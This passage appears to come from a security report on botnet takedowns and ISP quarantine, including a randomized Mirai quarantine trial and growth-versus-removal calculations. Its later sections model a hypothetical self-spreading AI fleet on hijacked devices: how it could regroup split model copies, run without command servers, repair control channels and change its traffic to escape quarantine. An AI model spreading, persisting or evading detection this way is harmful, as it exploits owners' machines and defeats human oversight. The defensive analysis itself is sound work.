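| Removing malware remotely | Authorities with a court's permission | The cleaned machines | The weakness, unless the authorities repair that too |
| Quarantine | The owner's internet provider | The household's machines while the quarantine lasts | Everything, until the owner acts |
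| Patching or replacing | The manufacturer or the owner | The machine, once it is clean and no longer vulnerable | Possibly the malware after a patch, nothing after a replacement |

Defenders often start with the command servers, because one action can affect hundreds of thousands of machines without any help from their owners. But operators can rent replacements. According to FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets*, Black Lotus Labs blocked traffic to more than 550 command servers of Kimwolf and its predecessor Aisuru in four months. The total later reached nearly 1,000.

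Remote removal leaves the operator with less to recover, but it is harder on a large scale. In November, US authorities said they had removed Gootloader, malware blamed for ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims, from more than 100 servers (Phillips (2026), in *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks, seizes web domains*). Removing malware from two million TV boxes would require legal permission in many countries, and a mistake could break the owners' devices.

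### A trial of quarantine

Internet providers can identify and contact the owners of infected household devices, which police and security companies usually can't. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) worked with a European provider that had several million customers to test what happens when a provider contacts those whose devices are infected with Mirai. The provider learned about the infections from daily lists compiled by the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that collects data on compromised machines.

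The provider's quarantine allowed access to only 41 websites, including banks, webmail and security tools. Any other address led to a page that explained the infection and how to remove it. Customers could restore their connection by describing on a form what they had done about the infection. After two quarantines within 30 days, they had to ask the provider's staff instead.

Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers to three groups. The provider sent the same e-mail to two groups of 40 and also quarantined one of those groups. It told the other 43 customers nothing for 14 days. The researchers looked for Mirai traffic from all these customers in Shadowserver's lists, a network telescope and decoy devices. They counted a customer as clean after 14 days only if no trace of Mirai appeared in the following 21 days either.

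| Group | Customers | Clean after 5 days | Clean after 14 days | Median duration of infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine and notice | 40 | 88% | 92% | 26 hours |
| E-mail only | 40 | 55% | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 60% | 74% | 66 hours |

E-mail alone had no measurable effect. Only 8 of the 16 e-mailed customers interviewed remembered the message. Quarantine made a statistically significant difference, although the groups were small. In an earlier, non-randomized part of the study, 88% of 97 quarantined customers were clean after 14 days, so the high cleanup rate under quarantine was probably not a fluke.

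Quarantine worked even though many customers misunderstood the problem. About a third told the provider they had run a virus scanner on their PC, which can't clean a camera or a video recorder. But around 40% of quarantined customers said they had disconnected a device, compared with 7.5% of those who received only an e-mail.

### Why so many infections disappeared without notice

Mirai normally runs only in a device's working memory, so switching the device off removes it. This helps to explain why 74% of customers who received no notice were clean after two weeks. About 37% of the infections in that group disappeared from the network telescope's records within an hour. Quarantine raised the share of clean customers by 18 percentage points over this already high rate of accidental cleaning.

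Malware that survives a reboot would probably lower both rates, as Çetin and colleagues expected. Unplugging the device would no longer be enough, and the owner might have to reset it or reinstall its software. The trial can't show whether quarantine would make a larger or smaller difference in that case.

Rebooting also leaves the device open to reinfection. In the laboratory, the researchers infected seven household devices, rebooted them and reconnected them to the internet. Six were reinfected, after average times ranging from under two minutes to 47 minutes. Yet only 5 of the 97 customers in the earlier part of the study had another infection in the next five months. The researchers considered several explanations, such as owners leaving devices disconnected, but found none that accounted for the result.

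An AI program that kept its weights only in memory would lose them at every reboot and have to download them again, almost 1 GB each time on one of Anthropic's TV boxes. Storing the weights permanently would avoid the repeated downloads but leave a large file that a scanner could find. Mirai's removal rates are therefore at best a rough guide to those of an AI fleet, and they probably overstate them if the fleet's programs survive reboots.

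### Removal against growth

A half-life makes it easier to compare removal with growth. Suppose the same proportion of the remaining infections disappears each day. If a share *s* remains after 14 days, the time in which half of the infections disappear is:

half-life = 14 × ln 2 / ln(1/*s*)

With quarantine, 8% of the infections remained, which gives a half-life of 3.8 days. Without notice, 26% remained, which gives 7.2 days.

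The real cleanup rate was not constant. Half of the quarantined customers were clean after 26 hours, much sooner than 3.8 days, but a few stayed infected far longer. Between the fifth and fourteenth days, the infected share fell only from 12% to 8%, a half-life of about 15 days. That drop represents only about two customers, so the half-life estimate is unreliable, but a small group of customers who never react could keep part of a fleet running.

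Now suppose the fleet would double every *D* days if nobody removed any machines, and removal has a half-life of *H* days. Its size after *t* days is:

size = starting size × 2^(*t*/*D* − *t*/*H*)

The fleet shrinks only if *D* is longer than *H*.

| Doubling time without removal | With the removal rate for no notice (half-life 7.2 days) | With the removal rate for quarantine (half-life 3.8 days) |
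|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Doubles every 2.8 days | Doubles every 4.2 days |
| 5 days | Doubles every 16 days | Halves every 17 days |
| 10 days | Halves every 26 days | Halves every 6 days |

Quarantine determines the outcome only in the middle row. A fleet with the spreading speed and initial success rate of the Qwen model in Anthropic's experiments would double in size about every two to four days. Quarantine would slow this growth considerably, and almost stop it at the slower end of that range, but the fleet would not shrink.

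If an operator instead recruits a steady 1,000 machines a day, as in the earlier example, and loses them at the no-notice rate, the fleet levels off at about 10,400 machines. Quarantine would lower that to about 5,500, roughly halving the operator's computing power but not ending the fleet.

#### What the calculation assumes

The figures for quarantine assume that every provider takes part. Çetin and colleagues found that only a fraction of providers had a quarantine system, and the provider in their trial did not know about most of its infected customers. On a typical day, the network telescope recorded about 150 infected addresses on the provider's network, while Shadowserver's lists contained about a tenth as many. If quarantine reached one machine in ten and the rest disappeared at the no-notice rate, the overall half-life would initially be about 6.6 days, only slightly shorter than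 the 7.2 days without any notice.

The calculation also assumes that defenders recognise each infection immediately. In the table's middle row, the fleet doubles every 16 days before quarantine begins and halves every 17 days afterwards, so each day of delay adds growth that takes about a day to reverse. If recognition takes a median of 9 months, as in the earlier estimate for gaming PCs, the fleet could run out of vulnerable machines to infect long before the first quarantine.

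Finally, the calculation assumes that cleaned machines stay clean. The five months of follow-up support this for Mirai, but the laboratory test doesn't. If half of the cleaned machines soon became infected again, the effective half-life with quarantine would double to 7.7 days.

Providers have little reason to make these assumptions true. A quarantine system costs money, and about half of the quarantined customers called the provider's help desk. Six of the 137 threatened to cancel their contracts, and some who ran small businesses from home said they had lost income. Çetin and colleagues suggested that governments may have to make providers legally responsible for acting. More than 87% of the Mirai addresses they recorded worldwide were on home broadband networks, so providers could reach more of the owners than most other organisations could.

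### What happened after takedowns

On March 19, 2026, the authorities announced their operation against Kimwolf and three other botnets, Aisuru, JackSkid and Mossad. It targeted the command servers and the people who ran them. JackSkid alone had averaged more than 150,000 victims a day in the first half of March, according to Black Lotus Labs data reported by The Hacker News.

Six days later, as the Russian magazine Xakep pointed out, XLab captured a sample of Dysphoria, a new botnet built partly on JackSkid's code. By mid-July the botnet had about 200,000 machines, according to XLab's *Botnet Rising Star*, published jointly with CNCERT, China's computer emergency response center. In August, Shadowserver listed about 296,000 compromised devices in *CRITICAL* (2026) and sent the details to the networks responsible for them. The larger number may partly reflect a different period or way of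 counting.

The timing does not prove that the operation caused Dysphoria. The first sample was captured on March 25, but the botnet could have existed earlier, and JackSkid's code may have passed to other people. Still, the operation had left many vulnerable devices without an operator. Ryan English of Black Lotus Labs told The Hacker News that several new botnets had copied the method Kimwolf used to grow very quickly.

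How well quarantine would have worked against Dysphoria depends on how the botnet started. If it grew from one machine on March 25 to 200,000 by mid-July, it doubled about every 6 days, even after losing some machines. If quarantine had raised its removal rate from that of Mirai infections whose owners weren't notified to that of quarantined Mirai infections, it would still have grown, doubling about every 27 days. If Dysphoria instead began with 10,000 machines taken over from JackSkid, it doubled only every 26 days, and the same change in removal rate would have made it shrink.

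A rival can also take over machines directly. Cryptopolitan's *FBI takes down major botnet but accidentally frees 95,000 devices* (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that an FBI operation freed the devices from one botnet and that another, Aisuru, soon captured more than a quarter of them, or at least 24,000. The operation was probably the one against RapperBot in August 2025. FastNetMon says Aisuru expanded to fill the gap after that takedown.

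JDY recovered much more slowly. It was the part of the KV botnet that scanned for vulnerable systems. After the US government acted against the botnet in late 2023 and early 2024, the part used for transferring data largely stopped working, but JDY survived. Black Lotus Labs counted about 650 machines in JDY at its low point in January 2024 and more than 1,500 in 2026.

That is one doubling in about two years, far slower than the fleets in the calculation grew. But JDY once consisted entirely of two models of Cisco router, and it now includes devices from at least seven manufacturers, so replacing all those routers would not have prevented its return. Lumen, Black Lotus Labs' parent company, advises owners to install updates and reboot their devices regularly, according to ITPro's *Security experts sound alarm over 'expanded' China-linked botnet*.

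### How investigators disabled Sality

Each machine in Sality's peer-to-peer network kept a limited list of "super peers", infected machines that others could reach directly from the internet. It checked every 40 minutes whether they were still online, and gradually dropped those that did not respond.

CrowdStrike used this routine to isolate the machines. Sality accepted any computer that followed its protocol, without checking who ran it, so investigators could join the network. They made the machines replace the real super peers in their lists with CrowdStrike's sinkholes. They started with the super peers because these connected the rest of the network.

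CrowdStrike could not contact most of the other machines directly, so it waited for them to contact a sinkhole during their regular checks and then cleared their lists too. Meanwhile, authorities in several countries seized domains from which the machines could have downloaded new malware.

The operator could not easily fix the weakness. Sality spread by attaching itself to other programs, so a new version would have competed with the old one for the same files and split the botnet. CrowdStrike therefore concluded that every flaw in the protocol was permanent. A peer-to-peer botnet whose operator could update it safely would be harder to attack.

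The operation isolated the remaining machines but did not clean them. Shadowserver is working with providers and national response teams to alert the owners. The authorities announced no arrests, and Martin notes that the operator may try to rebuild.

### Takedowns that lasted

Other operations had more lasting results. More than two years after the action against KV, Black Lotus Labs still described the botnet's data-transfer section as largely defunct. It attributes this partly to public disclosure of the botnet, so the takedown may not be the only cause. The machines in that section might also have moved to other botnets.

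Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?*, based on tracking from February to June 2026, found that the March operation significantly disrupted the Aisuru botnet but did not eliminate it. The botnet's operators had to concentrate their command servers and change their tactics.

Arresting the operator can prevent a botnet from returning under a new name. Investigators sinkholed Kelihos in 2012, but a botnet of that name was still active five years later. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* reports that in 2017 investigators combined another sinkhole with the arrest of Pyotr Levashov, who had also run Kelihos's predecessors, Storm and Waledac. In May 2026 Canadian police arrested a man suspected of running Kimwolf, KrebsOnSecurity reported, but the arrest came two months after the botnet's takedown and did not stop others from using the same devices.

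Defenders also have to cut all of a botnet's control channels at about the same time. In the 2014 operation against Gameover Zeus, CrowdStrike and its partners simultaneously corrupted the machines' peer lists, took control of the backup domains and disrupted the operator's servers. The operator could have regained control within hours through any channel left open. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* describes how investigators attacked all four control channels of a more recent botnet in one coordinated action.

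### If an AI repaired its own control system

No published case involves an AI that restores control of a fleet of hijacked machines after a takedown, so we can only speculate about the effects. Human operators provide a baseline. Kimwolf's developers added a backup channel in response to takedown attempts in December 2025, and Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the new version on February 3. Dysphoria's developers changed its control system several times between late April and late June.

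An AI might make such changes in hours instead of weeks, but it could deliver them only if defenders had missed a channel to the machines. Once CrowdStrike had isolated a Sality machine, the operator could not send it a repair, however quickly he wrote one.

A more important difference is that some machines might not need orders. Most botnet programs wait for instructions, so losing the command server stops much of their work. A gaming PC with its own complete model could continue its task or choose a new one without contacting a server. Sality is a limited precedent, because malware already installed on its isolated machines remains active. Sinkholing such an AI fleet would keep its copies from coordinating but would not stop them from using the owners' processors.

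TV boxes are easier to disrupt when each copy of a model is split across a group of them. If defenders cut off 10% of the boxes at random, only about 21% of the groups of fifteen would still be complete, so almost four fifths of the copies would stop. But the remaining boxes could in principle form new groups and bring output back to 90% of its original level. Replacing one missing part of a model would mean transferring about 0.9 GB, which takes six minutes at an upload speed of 20 megabits a second. An AI that regrouped the boxes automatically would recover most of the lost output, unless defenders removed boxes faster than it could regroup them.

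Repairs can also attract attention. In February 2026 Kimwolf's operators tried to connect 700,000 infected devices to I2P, an anonymity network that normally has 15,000 to 20,000, and accidentally crippled it, according to the security company DataDome. An AI might make fewer such mistakes. But the small models that fit on household devices don't look capable of complex repairs yet, because they could not spread in Anthropic's test network without direction from the much larger GLM-5.2. If a fleet relied on a few GPU servers for repairs, removing those servers first would leave the other machines much less able to recover.

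Quarantine could work whether a person or an AI controlled the fleet, because the provider blocks the connection itself. An infected PC could keep computing, but it could not deliver its results until the owner restored access. However, the provider has to know which customers to quarantine. Researchers could follow Mirai for months because its scanning traffic kept the same distinctive feature. If an AI changed its programs and traffic often enough, homes could drop off the provider's list while their machines were still infected.
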